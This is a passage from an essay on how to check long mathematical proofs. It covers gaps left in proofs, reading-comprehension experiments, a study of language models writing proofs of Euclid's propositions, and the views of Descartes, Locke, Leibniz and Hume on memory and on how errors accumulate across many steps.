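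*Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include O'Reilly and McNamara, reports a much larger test that found no reversal. The researchers randomly assigned 511 high-school students to a version of a reading test with many explicit connections or one with few. On a test about ecosystems, students averaged 15.2 points out of 33 with many connections and 15.0 with few. On one about women's suffrage, they averaged 11.2 and 11.4. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on students' prior knowledge. Prior knowledge did predict scores, and knowing how to apply ideas generally predicted them better than knowing basic facts.

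But the larger study doesn't overturn the recruits' results. McCarthy and colleagues added and removed connecting words and repeated terms without considering whether the test questions depended on them, whereas Britton and Gülgöz looked for the places where a reader had to work something out. The McCarthy analysis was also preliminary, and one of its statistical models found a small benefit from the explicit version of the suffrage texts. The evidence that gaps hurt readers with little background is fairly good, but the evidence that they help experts is weak, and I would not want an author to leave steps out of a proof because of it.

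### Gaps that mathematicians leave on purpose

Authors leave steps out of proofs because a proof with every step written out would be too long to read. *How much detail should go into a proof?*, a Purdue University note by the mathematician Kiril Datchev, illustrates the choice with three versions of a proof that 2 has a positive square root.

The shortest version uses the graph of y = x². The curve rises without a break from height 1 at x = 1 to height 4 at x = 2, so it must pass through height 2 on the way. The second version cites the intermediate value theorem, which justifies this step. The third proves the theorem. In this case, the proof takes all the numbers between 1 and 2 whose squares are less than 2, finds the smallest number c that none of them exceeds, and concludes that c² = 2 because the curve has no breaks.

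Even the third version doesn't explain why c² must be exactly 2. If c² were less than 2, numbers slightly larger than c would also have squares less than 2, so c would not be an upper limit. If c² were more than 2, some number slightly smaller than c would also be an upper limit, so c would not be the smallest one. A mathematics student can work this out in a minute, and an expert would find it tedious to read.

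The logician Gottlob Frege tried to remove all such gaps. In 1879 he published a notation meant to expose, in the translation Datchev quotes, "every presupposition that tries to sneak in unnoticed". Frege compared it to a microscope, which is better than the eye for fine detail but worse for almost everything else. Purdue University's note concludes that authors should match the size of the gaps to the level they are working at.

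An author who omits a routine step has usually, but not always, thought it through. The philosopher Don Fallis, in *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003), distinguished several situations that look alike on the page. The author may have the whole argument in mind and write down only part of it, may have a faulty argument in mind, or may never have gone through the details, as when someone writes "the other case is similar" without working it out. Fallis argued that mathematicians knowingly leave gaps of this last kind and that their colleagues accept it. In some proofs, nobody in the field has gone through the details.

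The first proof in Euclid's *Elements* has a gap that mathematicians closed only in the nineteenth century, some two thousand years after he wrote it, by adding new axioms. Euclid wants to build a triangle with three equal sides on a given line. He draws a circle around each end of the line, passing through the other end, and uses a point where the circles cross as the third corner. His postulates, the basic assumptions he starts from, don't guarantee that the circles cross, and readers supply that step by looking at the diagram. As he states them, the postulates allow a plane containing only the points whose coordinates are ratios of whole numbers. If the ends of the line are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the third corner should be at a height of √3/2, which is not such a ratio, so this plane has no point there.

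### What mathematicians and students do at a gap

Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged whether short arguments were valid proofs (*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, 2012). The students spent a larger share of their time looking at the formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock took as a sign that they were working out the unstated reasoning that linked the lines.

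Eye movements show where a person is looking but not why. Someone might look back to test a step or because she has lost her place. Testing is a plausible interpretation here because the unstated reasons are the ones that link the lines, and the students, who looked back less, had less practice at finding them. Despite their extra effort, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether even these short arguments were valid.

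Students can learn to do more of this work. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), Hodds, Alcock and Inglis tested a short booklet that taught students to stop after each line of a proof and explain it to themselves using earlier lines, the theorem or things they already knew. The booklet warned them that rewording a line is not the same as explaining it. Trained students gave better explanations and scored higher on a comprehension test than untrained ones. In a second experiment, the training also changed students' eye movements as they read. In a third, held in ordinary lectures, some of the benefit remained about three weeks later.

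A related result from prose suggests that explaining matters most where the text leaves things out. Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2010), in *Contributions of Self-Explanation to Comprehension of High- and Low-Cohesion Texts*, had people explain a text to themselves as they read. When neighbouring sentences were poorly connected, the quality of people's explanations was generally more closely related to how well they understood the text, even after controlling for what they already knew. This correlation doesn't show that explaining caused the understanding, but it fits the training experiments.

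Giving students ready-made explanations has been less successful. Alcock designed e-Proofs, which present a proof on screen with spoken commentary on each line. They did no better than plain text in the 2010 experiment that Fuller and colleagues describe. In a later study, Somali Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) found that students who used an e-Proof retained less of the proof than students who studied the ordinary written version. Listening to a good explanation may feel enough like producing one that students stop trying. If so, an author who fills every gap makes the proof easier to check but does not ensure that readers understand it.

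### Why readers miss gaps

The wording of a sentence can make a reader miss an error. Clark and Haviland describe an experiment by Hornby in which people heard a sentence, saw a picture for a twentieth of a second, and said whether the sentence was true of it. If the picture showed a girl petting a cat, "It is the boy who is petting the cat" would have an error in the new information, while "It is the girl who is petting the dog" would have an error in the information presented as given. People missed errors in the new information 39 per cent of the time and errors in the given information 72 per cent of the time.

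Readers of a proof have far longer than a twentieth of a second, so the percentages don't carry over. But proofs often put assumptions in the given part of a sentence. "The new number has a prime factor" is a claim a reader might question. "The new number's prime factor is not on the list" directs the reader's attention to the list and treats the existence of the factor as settled. Phrases such as "the largest such number" or "the point where the curves meet" do the same thing. It helps to turn each one back into a claim, such as "there is a largest such number" or "the curves meet", and ask whether it is true.

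Readers also overestimate how much they have understood. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth, in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, write out step by step how some of them worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower, because trying to explain the devices had shown people what they didn't know. Ratings held up better for other kinds of knowledge, such as how to carry out a procedure or what happens in a film.

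Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they could work out by looking at a device for an explanation they already know. Readers of a printed proof could make the same mistake, since every line is visible and each follows the last in a familiar way. None of these experiments used proofs, but the students Fuller and colleagues tested were also poor judges of their own understanding. The feeling of having followed a step is therefore weak evidence that the step is complete, and writing down why the step holds is a better test.

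### Machine-written proofs of Euclid's propositions

If gaps hurt inexperienced readers, proofs with fewer gaps should suit them better. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, seem to write such proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went through the full set three times, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each went through it once. For each proposition, the model received the statement and the definitions, assumptions and earlier propositions it was allowed to cite, but not Euclid's proof.

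The researchers compared the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid. They scored each pair of proofs by dividing the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If Heath cites A, B and C and a model cites B, C, D and E, the score is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. The average score was about 0.37 between a model's proof and Heath's, and about 0.68 between two machine-written proofs.

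The models' proofs rested more often on the foundations. About 40 per cent of Claude Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and what Euclid calls common notions, such as the rule that equals added to equals are equal. In Heath the figure was 13 per cent. The models also cited more overall and reached further back:

| | Heath | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
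| Citations in all 465 proofs | 1,889 | about 3,575 | over 4,900 | over 4,900 |
| Average words per proof | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |

About two-thirds of Claude Opus's proofs followed the same argument as Heath's at a different level of detail, often stating a basic assumption that Heath leaves implicit. About a quarter used a different argument. For one proposition about ratios, Heath cites three earlier theorems and argues by contradiction, while Claude Opus worked directly from the definition of equal ratios. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

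Li and colleagues expect proofs like these to be harder to read, because a reader has to follow more citations, trace how they depend on one another and look further back for them, but they didn't test any readers. The experiments on prose could support the opposite prediction for a beginner, who may need the basic facts that Heath omits. An expert who knows the later theorems as single chunks would probably find the same proof slow. A comprehension test could settle this if it included both kinds of reader and separated the effect of extra detail from the effect of a different route.

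Some of the difference in citations may also arise because the models were told to list everything they used, whereas Heath followed the habits of a scholarly edition, in which nobody cites a definition every time it matters. Heath is only one human baseline, and the *Elements* is very different from modern research mathematics.

The study also doesn't show that the machine-written proofs are free of gaps. Another AI system judged them, and human experts reviewed the proofs it marked as faulty and a sample of those that took a different route. Claude Opus made 26 errors in 1,395 attempts, which it then corrected, and the judge found none by the other two models. But the judge counted a proof as valid unless it had a defect from a short list. Euclid's postulates don't guarantee that the circles in his first proof cross, and the models could cite nothing stronger, so any proof they gave of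 that proposition must have a gap, including those the judge counted as error-free.

### Sorting the gaps

The most useful habit from these studies is to explain each step in writing, and a checker can turn it into a routine:

1. Name everything the step rests on, including facts that the text doesn't mention.
2. Say why those things are enough. Rewording the step doesn't count.
3. Look for claims hidden in phrases such as "the factor" or "the point", and add them to the list.
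4. Wherever the text doesn't state something the step needs, record a gap, even if filling it takes only a moment.

Here is the result for the proof about primes:

| Line | Rests on | Why that is enough | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Line 1 | People can multiply any finite list of numbers | Nothing, but the word "finite" matters |
| 3 | Line 2 | Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor | That fact, and that the new number is greater than 1 |
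| 4 | Line 2 | Each listed prime divides the product exactly, leaving the added 1 | That primes are greater than 1, since dividing by 1 never leaves a remainder |
| 5 | Lines 3 and 4 | A factor leaves no remainder, but every listed prime leaves 1 | What "factor" means |
| 6 | Line 5 | A prime is missing from the list | Nothing |

The next step is to decide who can fill each gap. The reader can fill all of those in the table, and she should write each missing sentence down rather than assume she could. Someone who believes the new number is prime may notice, while writing, that she has no reason to believe it. Trying examples is a useful extra test, but the new number is prime in five examples in a row before 30,031, which is not prime.

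Other gaps need a specialist. An author may write that a step follows "by a standard argument" from a field the reader doesn't know. The reader can ask the author or an expert for the argument or an exact reference, then check whether the cited theorem's conditions hold in the proof. If they only assure her that the step is well known, she learns only that somebody else may have checked it. If two specialists give different arguments, she should record both, since one may work where the other fails.

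Gaps that nobody has filled can be hard to recognise, because each specialist may assume that another has done the work. Experts may also disagree about whether a gap exists, as they do over one step in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. A checker who has asked for the missing argument and received none should write out the missing statement in full and attach it to the result as an assumption. The rest of the proof may still be sound, but it shows only that the result holds if the missing statement is true.

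## Going through the whole chain while relying on memory

A reader who has filled the gaps in a long proof, or written them down as assumptions, still has to follow the proof from the first step to the last. By the end, she only remembers accepting the early steps. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether she then knows the conclusion. The answer affects whether she should reread, keep better notes or carry on.

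### Descartes and the chain

René Descartes took up the problem in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished handbook of method. In Rule III, he allows only two routes to certain knowledge, intuition and deduction. He uses *intuition* to mean a conception so clear to an attentive mind that it leaves no room for doubt, rather than a hunch. For example, anyone can see by intuition that a triangle has just three sides. *Deduction* means drawing a necessary conclusion from things already known for certain.

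Deduction needs intuition at every step. To infer that 2 + 2 equals 3 + 1, a person must see that 2 + 2 makes 4, that 3 + 1 makes 4, and that the equality follows from those two facts. She can see all of this at once, but she can't do the same with a deduction of fifty steps. Descartes compares such a deduction to a chain too long to take in at a glance. Someone who has followed the chain and remembers that each link joins the next knows that the last link connects to the first. Her certainty about the conclusion therefore depends partly on her memory.

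In Rule VII, Descartes offers a remedy for weak memory. He supposes that he has learned how A compares with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E. He still doesn't see how A compares with E, and he can't work it out unless he remembers all four relations. So he runs through them several times, grasping each one as he moves to the next, until he is so quick that he leaves "hardly any parts to the care of memory" and seems to see the whole at once. Rule XI repeats the advice and adds that following it makes the conclusion more certain.

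Descartes doesn't say what the relations are, but the procedure is easier to judge with numbers:

- A is twice B.
- B is three times C.
- C is half of D.
- D is four times E.

On her first pass, a reader works out that A is twice B, then six times C, then three times D, and finally twelve times E. At each step she needs only her latest result and the next relation. After a few passes she can recite "two, six, three, twelve" in a couple of seconds.

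### Whether speed reduces the reliance on memory

Quick repetition helps because the reader refreshes each relation before she forgets it, much as people repeat digits to themselves in a memory test. If she makes an arithmetic mistake on one pass, she will probably get a different answer on the next, which will alert her to the error.

But suppose she misremembers the third relation as "C is twice D". Every pass now gives two, six, twelve, forty-eight, and she reaches the wrong answer more fluently each time. Working backwards from E to A tests her arithmetic well, but it also gives forty-eight because she is still using the wrong relation. She can find the mistake only by looking at the original list.

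With enough practice, she may also stop working out the answer and recite "twelve" as she would a phone number. Changing a link exposes this. If D were five times E, a reader who is still following the relations could say almost immediately that A would be fifteen times E.

Speed therefore reduces how long she must remember each relation, but she still relies on memory. Descartes may have seen this, since he claims only that hardly any parts are left to memory and that he *seems* to see the whole. The method also fails for long chains. At one step per second, a single pass through six thousand steps takes 100 minutes, and by then the beginning is no longer fresh. Repetition suits groups of about four to ten steps, the size Lamport recommends.

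Descartes also warns that people who deduce things in haste skip steps without noticing, and that the smallest omission destroys the certainty of the conclusion. In other rules, he tells the reader to dwell on the smallest and easiest points until she sees them clearly (Rule IX), and to stop when she reaches something she can't grasp well enough (Rule VIII). A checker should therefore go through a group slowly at first and speed up only once every step in it is clear.

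Repetition is more useful for understanding. Descartes says its chief advantage is that it shows how simple statements depend on one another. His example is a series of numbers in constant proportion, such as 3, 6, 12, 24, 48. Anyone who has the first two can find the rest one at a time. Finding the number between 3 and 12 is harder because it involves two equal ratios at once, and finding the two numbers between 3 and 24 is harder still. Finding the three numbers between 3 and 48 is easier, because the reader can find the middle one, 12, and then find 6 and 24 separately. Someone who has thought about how the terms depend on one another will notice that the problem can be split this way.

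Some conclusions rest on many separate facts instead of a single line of steps. For these, Descartes prescribes *enumeration*, an orderly survey of everything relevant, careful enough to make certain that nothing important is missing. The survey must be more complete for some claims than for others. To say how many kinds of bodily thing there are, a person has to list every kind and distinguish each from the others. To show that the soul is not bodily, Descartes thinks it is enough to sort all bodies into a few classes and show that the soul belongs to none of them.

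A checker can use enumeration in a whole check by listing the cases that a proof must cover and ticking them off. She needs to cover every case, which Descartes' third example does not do. He says that one can show that a circle encloses more area than any other figure of equal perimeter by proving it for some figures and extending the result to the rest. The theorem is true, but proving a few cases doesn't prove it, just as finding five primes in a row didn't prove that Euclid's new number is always prime.

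### Locke on intermediate ideas

The English philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), also divided knowledge into what people see directly and what they reach by steps. A person sees directly that three is more than two, but not that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. She can't lay the three angles beside two right angles and compare them, so she has to find other angles that connect them. In the usual proof, she draws a line through the top corner parallel to the base. The angles on either side of the top angle equal the two angles at the base, and together with the top angle they make a straight line, which is two right angles.

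Locke calls the things that make the connection intermediate ideas. The person must see directly that each one connects to the next. If she can't, she needs another intermediate idea between the two. A checker can therefore stop dividing a step once she sees the connection directly, though this assumes that she can distinguish seeing a connection from merely feeling that there is one.

According to Locke, knowledge that people reach in this way is certain but less clear than direct perception. He compares it to a face reflected from one mirror to a second and then to a third, which stays recognisable for a while but grows dimmer with each reflection. This describes quite well how a long proof feels, because the reader's grasp of why each step is true fades as the proof goes on. It would be misleading as a description of truth, since whatever follows from true statements is also true, even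 after a thousand steps.

Locke has a separate explanation for why long proofs go wrong. A person must keep every step exactly in mind and be sure that she has left nothing out. In long deductions memory often fails at this, so people take falsehoods for demonstrations. (David Hume later argued that human fallibility should make a person less confident with every further step.)

The obvious remedy is to write things down. Locke thought that people had found demonstration easiest in mathematics partly because they can record numbers and figures in "visible and lasting marks", which fix the ideas more exactly than words usually do. In Rule XII, Descartes suggests putting diagrams in front of the eyes and making them as compact as possible while still guarding against a lapse of memory. If the list of relations is on paper, a reader who wrongly thinks that C is twice D will correct the mistake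 when she next looks at the list.

However, paper preserves her statements better than her judgement of them. A tick beside line 40 reminds her that she once found the line sound, but it doesn't bring back what she saw when she checked it. If she was wrong, the tick will mislead her every time she returns to the line.

### Leibniz on thinking with signs

Locke's account requires the reader to perceive the connection between ideas at every step. The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), had already pointed out that people mostly reason without having all the ideas in mind. His example was a polygon with a thousand equal sides. When he thought about it, he didn't consider what a side, equality or a thousand is. He used the words and remembered that he knew what they meant. He called this blind or symbolic thinking,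 and found it in algebra, arithmetic and almost everywhere else.

Long multiplication shows how well it can work. To multiply 347 by 28, a person writes 2,776 for 347 × 8 and 6,940 for 347 × 20, then adds them to get 9,716, without imagining 347 of anything. The chain of relations is just as easy in symbols. A equals 2 × 3 × ½ × 4 × E, and she can multiply the numbers in any order without thinking about B, C or D.

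She still relies on memory, but only for a few rules that she has used thousands of times, and she writes the results on paper. This is a much better use of a weak memory than trying to retain thousands of separate steps. The extra risk is that a rule she has learned wrongly will spoil every step where she applies it.

Leibniz was more worried about signs that don't stand for anything. The phrase "the fastest motion" is contradictory, though people understand the words and may think they have an idea of it. Suppose a wheel turns with the fastest motion. If one spoke extended past the rim, its end would move faster than the rim, so the rim's motion would not be the fastest. "The largest prime" is equally easy to understand, but Euclid proved that there isn't one. Someone who began a proof with "let *p* be the largest prime" could follow all the rules of algebra and still reach an absurd conclusion.

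Leibniz therefore wanted people to show that what they define is possible before drawing conclusions from the definition. He also wanted the conclusion of an argument to follow from its form, as in a correct calculation. Someone making such an argument includes every premise it needs and either proves each one or states it as an assumption, on which the conclusion then depends. He thought this safer than Descartes' advice to accept whatever one perceives clearly and distinctly, since careless people often think they perceive clearly when they don't.

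This is the most useful of the three accounts for checking a long proof. The checker needn't keep every idea in mind, provided that the rules are sound and she checks their conditions each time. But following rules won't make her understand the result. Leibniz called knowledge "intuitive" only when a person has all the parts of a complex notion in mind at once, and he treated this as a matter of degree.

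### Whether remembering a step adds a premise

In the twentieth century, philosophers returned to Descartes' chain to ask what kind of knowledge it gives. Philosophers have traditionally held that people know mathematics *a priori*, meaning that their justification doesn't depend on sensory experience. But a reader's belief that her memory works presumably comes from experience. If she needs that belief to get to the end of a proof, her justification for the theorem rests partly on evidence about her own memory.

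*Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* quotes a passage from *Theory of Knowledge* (1977) in which Roderick Chisholm accepts this conclusion. He argued that someone who must rely on memory during a proof is using statements about what she happens to remember as premises. He was willing to call the result demonstrative knowledge in a broad sense, but not an a priori demonstration. On this view, a reader of Euclid who has forgotten why line 3 holds would really begin line 5 with "I remember establishing that the new number has a prime factor, and my memory is reliable."

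Tyler Burge disagreed in *Content Preservation* (1993). He began from the same passage of Descartes, set aside the claim of certainty, and argued that knowledge gained from a long deduction is a priori. In his account, memory keeps a statement available with the force it had when the reader accepted it. When she relies on line 3 at line 5, her premise is line 3 itself, not a fact about her own past.

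David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith (1997) quote Burge's main argument in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*. All reasoning takes time, so it all relies on memory. If a justification had to include a premise about memory because we might forget something, every justification would need one, even for 2 + 2 = 3 + 1. Burge found this unacceptable, and distinguished relying on memory from using premises about it. Adding such a premise wouldn't stop the reader from relying on memory, because she would have to remember the premise while she used it.

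His position is more plausible if we distinguish remembering a fact from remembering an event. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* points out that a person can remember that Plato taught Aristotle without remembering Plato teaching him. Likewise, a reader can remember that the new number has a prime factor without remembering checking it, and line 5 depends only on that fact. Burge did allow that premises about memory become part of the argument when someone has a special reason to doubt her memory, such as discovering that she has been misremembering relations all afternoon.

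### What the memory depends on

One of Christensen and Kornblith's two objections concerns Annie, who believes Pythagoras' theorem but has forgotten how she learned it. She may have worked through a proof or heard it from another student. If her belief isn't a priori even when she once proved it, then memory doesn't preserve a priori justification. If it is a priori simply because she remembers it, then so is her belief that George Washington was president, since she just remembers that too.

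A defender of Burge can answer that it depends on how Annie learned the theorem. Two people with the same beliefs and memories today could then have different kinds of justification, because one worked through the proof twenty years ago and the other took a student's word for it. Christensen and Kornblith admitted that this consequence doesn't refute the answer, though many philosophers would dislike it. A checker has good reason to accept it, because when two people say a lemma is fine, it matters a great deal which of them has checked it, even if neither can now remember.

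The other objection, which is more troubling for a checker, is that people partly rebuild their memories using other things they believe. Christensen and Kornblith imagine Sophie and Sam, who both learned for good reasons that the Vikings reached America before Columbus, and have both forgotten those reasons. Sophie still remembers the fact because it fits with what she learned in an excellent course. Sam remembers it only because it fits with a crackpot's book, which credits the Vikings with inventing the electric light bulb but doesn't mention who reached America first. Christensen and Kornblith conclude that only Sophie's belief is justified.

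The same thing could happen to a reader of Euclid. Suppose she accepts line 3 for the right reason, that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor, and then forgets the reason. A week later she still remembers line 3, which is true, but only because it fits her mistaken belief that the new number is itself prime. Nothing would feel wrong to her. Christensen and Kornblith don't claim that this happens to every mathematical belief, and they leave open how often people can reason a priori in practice.

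### Later replies

Burge (1997) answered them in *Interlocution, perception, and memory*. According to Matthew McGrath's *Memory and Epistemic Conservatism*, Burge accepted that memory preserves justification generally, not only during a single stretch of reasoning. Elsewhere, Burge argued that a reader who returns to a premise must still have her original justification for it, or she would have to prove it again before going on.

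McGrath doubts that a remembered belief has to rest on its original justification. When he uses a statement he proved last week, he may have forgotten the proof, and if someone asks about it, he will say that he proved it last week. He also thinks it can be rational to keep a belief formed on poor grounds. Suppose a man once believed his six-year-old son's false claim that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. If he has forgotten where the belief came from and has no reason to doubt it, abandoning it would make no more sense to him than abandoning the rest of his knowledge of history. McGrath concludes that people may rationally keep a belief they already have unless they acquire a special reason to give it up.

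This is a sensible account of what people may keep believing, but it sets too low a standard for verification. A checker who wrongly approved a lemma last month may be rational to keep believing it, yet nobody has verified the lemma. McGrath himself doesn't dispute that *knowledge* depends on how someone formed a belief.

Krista Lawlor, in *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation*, defends Burge on a narrower point, that memory preserves the content of a thought. She proposes that a later thought takes its content from an earlier one, somewhat as "it" takes its meaning from an earlier noun, though she denies that people have literal pronouns in their heads. If she is right, a reader can go on thinking about "that prime factor" without describing it again. But preserving a statement's content isn't the same as preserving a good reason to believe it, so her account doesn't answer the story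 of Sam.

*Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* examines an assumption that would also support Chisholm's position. On this assumption, people have a justified belief only if it is self-evident or they can call to mind an argument for it, along with arguments for any premises that are not self-evident. Nobody can call a whole long proof to mind, so Chisholm would be right that long deductions don't yield a priori justified belief. Even after a short proof, a person would lose her a priori justification as she forgot the steps. The paper treats these consequences as a reason to doubt the assumption. In the strictest version, which allows only self-evident starting points, nobody could have a justified belief in complex mathematics.

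Burge has the better account of how people use earlier steps, since a proof about primes is still only about primes when the reader relies on her memory of those steps. But his account gives her no way to notice that she has remembered a step wrongly, or for the wrong reason. She needs evidence from outside her memory to notice that.

### Rehearse, record or trust the rules

On Descartes' account, a checker should go through the steps repeatedly from memory. This is worth doing for any group of steps small enough to run through in a few seconds, especially if she wants to see how they depend on one another. She should reread the steps on the page between passes so that she doesn't rehearse a mistake.

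Locke's account favours keeping records, and the modern dispute suggests what should go in them. If Chisholm is right, facts about the checker are part of the evidence, so she should note what she checked, when, and whether she worked it out or took somebody's word for it. The stories of Annie and Sam point the same way. An entry for the lemma in the proof about the square root of 2 might read:

> *If 2 divides the square of a whole number, it divides the number.* I worked through this in full on Tuesday, using ordinary arithmetic, and found it sound, with no gaps. Steps 2 and 3 use it.

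When she reaches step 3, she compares it with the lemma's exact wording instead of her memory of it. If the author rewords the lemma on Wednesday, the date shows that she checked the old version.

Following Leibniz, she can trust a reliable procedure wherever a step is a calculation or applies a known rule. She should first confirm that the rule's conditions hold and that any newly defined object exists. She can then carry out the step by manipulating the symbols alone.

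She can't recheck every old step each time she uses it because, as Burge recognized, she would never get past the beginning. McGrath's rule is a reasonable default. She doesn't recheck an entry until she has a special reason to doubt it, such as a change in the wording, a use under new conditions, or an error in something else she checked the same day.

She can also test her earlier verdicts by picking twenty old entries at random and checking them again from the start, without looking at what she decided before. If one verdict was wrong, the same error rate across six thousand steps would mean about 300 wrong verdicts, though twenty is a small sample.

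## How small doubts about steps add up to doubt about the result

A checker who finds one wrong verdict among twenty old entries has reason to doubt the other 5,980. She can't say which of them are wrong, but the conclusion relies on all of them, so she should be less sure of it, though it's hard to work out how much less.

### Hume's two arguments

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that "all knowledge degenerates into probability" because people make mistakes when they apply the rules of mathematics, even though the rules themselves are certain. He concludes that anyone who finishes a proof should consider how often her reasoning has gone wrong before, and treat the conclusion as probable.

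Hume's example is a long addition. Nobody claims to be certain of the total of a very long column of figures. If someone removes the figures one at a time until only two are left, probability doesn't suddenly become certainty at any point. Hume adds that if each addition were certain, the total would be certain too. He is right, because any number of certainties taken together are still certain. Since the total is not certain, some of the additions can't be, and since they are all much alike, he concludes that none of them is.

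Earlier in the *Treatise*, Hume had said that people can carry a chain of reasoning in algebra or arithmetic to any length and keep perfect certainty. The two passages are compatible if the earlier one is about the rules and the later one about the people using them.

Hume then argues that when a person estimates her own reliability, she is making another judgement, which could also be wrong. He says she should correct for that, then correct the correction, and so on forever. Each correction takes away a little confidence, so in the end she has none left. De Pierris says in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning* that commentators have concentrated on this argument, but finds the earlier one much more interesting. The earlier argument is also more useful to a checker, because the one about endless correction doesn't work.

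Even an endless series of reductions need not take away all of a checker's confidence. If the first correction lowers her confidence by one percentage point, the next by half a point, the next by a quarter and so on, she never loses more than two points. A correction also need not be a reduction. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, points out that people have no general reason to think their confidence is too high rather than too low. If a checker believes she is right 99 per cent of the time, but thinks the true figure could equally well be 98 or 100, the average is still 99.

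Schechter also gives a practical reason to stop correcting. People have limited time and attention, and someone who checks her own reasoning too much may introduce more errors than she removes. Hume didn't expect anyone to lose all belief, because he thought the corrections soon become too strained to have much influence. He took this as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought.

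### Two hundred steps

Hume's claim about long calculations is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a result needs all *n* steps of its proof, and each step has a chance *e* of being wrong. Suppose also that the errors are independent, which means that an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Any one step is sound with probability 1 − *e*, two are both sound with probability (1 − *e*)², and all of them are sound with probability

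(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each of 200 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Greater care allows more steps before an error becomes likely, but it doesn't remove the problem. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* that a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error even if only one step in a thousand is wrong.

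Suppose Ruth reads the 200-step proof, catches 80 per cent of the errors and repairs them without adding new ones. The chance of an error in each step falls to 0.002, and the chance that every step is sound rises to 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent. If Omar then checks it as well as Ruth did, and is no more likely to miss an error because she missed it, the chance of an error in each step falls to 0.0004 and the chance that every step is sound rises to about 92 per cent.

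Hume observed that a mathematician grows more confident in his proof each time he runs over it, more so when his friends approve it, and most of all when the whole learned world does. But these gains depend on each reading catching errors that the earlier ones missed.

### When readers miss the same errors

Ruth and Omar may have had the same teacher and learned the same false lemma. Suppose that one error in ten is invisible to both of them, and that each catches eight-ninths of the rest, or 80 per cent of all errors. Of every 100 errors, both miss the ten invisible ones and about one of the other 90.

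| Who has read the proof | Errors left per 10,000 steps | Chance that all 200 steps are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 13% |
| Ruth | 20 | 67% |
| Ruth and Omar, who miss errors independently | 4 | 92% |
| Ruth and Omar, who share a blind spot | 11 | 80% |
| Ruth and Omar, who miss exactly the same errors | 20 | 67% |

Adding more readers with the same blind spot would help very little, because they would all miss the same ten of every hundred errors. No matter how many readers checked the proof, the chance that the whole proof was sound would stay below 82 per cent.

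Ruth and Omar couldn't discover this by comparing their lists of errors. Suppose they have read many proofs containing 100 errors in all. Each has found 80, and about 71 are on both lists. If they assumed that they missed errors independently, they would expect Omar to have found the same share of the errors on Ruth's list as of all errors, and would estimate the total as 80 × 80 ÷ 71, or about 90. They have found 89 between them, so they would think only one was left, when there are actually 11. To find the others, they need a reader with different training or a different method of checking.

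Errors in different steps can also occur together. For example, a tired checker may approve a whole page of bad steps. Whether or not errors are independent, the chance that at least one step is wrong is never more than the sum of the chances for the individual steps, a rule called the *union bound*. The sum can be too high because it counts cases with several wrong steps more than once, but it can never be too low.

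After two independent readers have checked the proof, the doubts about its steps add up to 200 × 0.0004, or 0.08, so the chance that all the steps are sound is at least 92 per cent, however the remaining errors cluster. Before anyone has read the proof, the sum is 2, which sets no useful limit because no probability can exceed 1. The chance that every step is sound could then be anything from zero, if the errors are spread out so that some step is always wrong, to 99 per cent, if the steps are always either all right or all wrong.

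The union bound uses the chance that an error survives both readings, so shared blind spots still matter. If nobody knows how far Ruth and Omar miss the same errors, the cautious assumption is that Omar caught nothing new, and the bound then guarantees only a 60 per cent chance that every step is correct. To use the bound to be 95 per cent sure of a proof with six thousand steps, a checker must reduce the chance of error in each step to one in 120,000.

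### Whether a long deduction gives knowledge

A careful author therefore has good reason to believe each statement in her book, and also that at least one of them is false. The philosopher D. C. Makinson described this in 1965 as the paradox of the preface, after the part of a book where authors apologise for remaining errors. If she should believe whatever follows from her beliefs, she should believe that the book contains no errors, yet she knows that it probably contains some.

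One response is to treat belief as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. David Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that logic limits how confident a person may be in different statements but doesn't require all her beliefs to be consistent. An author can then be 99 per cent sure of each of 200 statements and 13 per cent sure of all of them together without contradicting herself. This seems the right way to describe a checker's confidence.

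Someone who reaches the end of a long deduction may not *know* the conclusion. Philosophers who doubted that they do usually pointed to the number of premises. If twenty independent premises each have a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all are true is about 36 per cent. A deduction from a single premise looks safer, because a statement's consequences are at least as probable as the statement itself.

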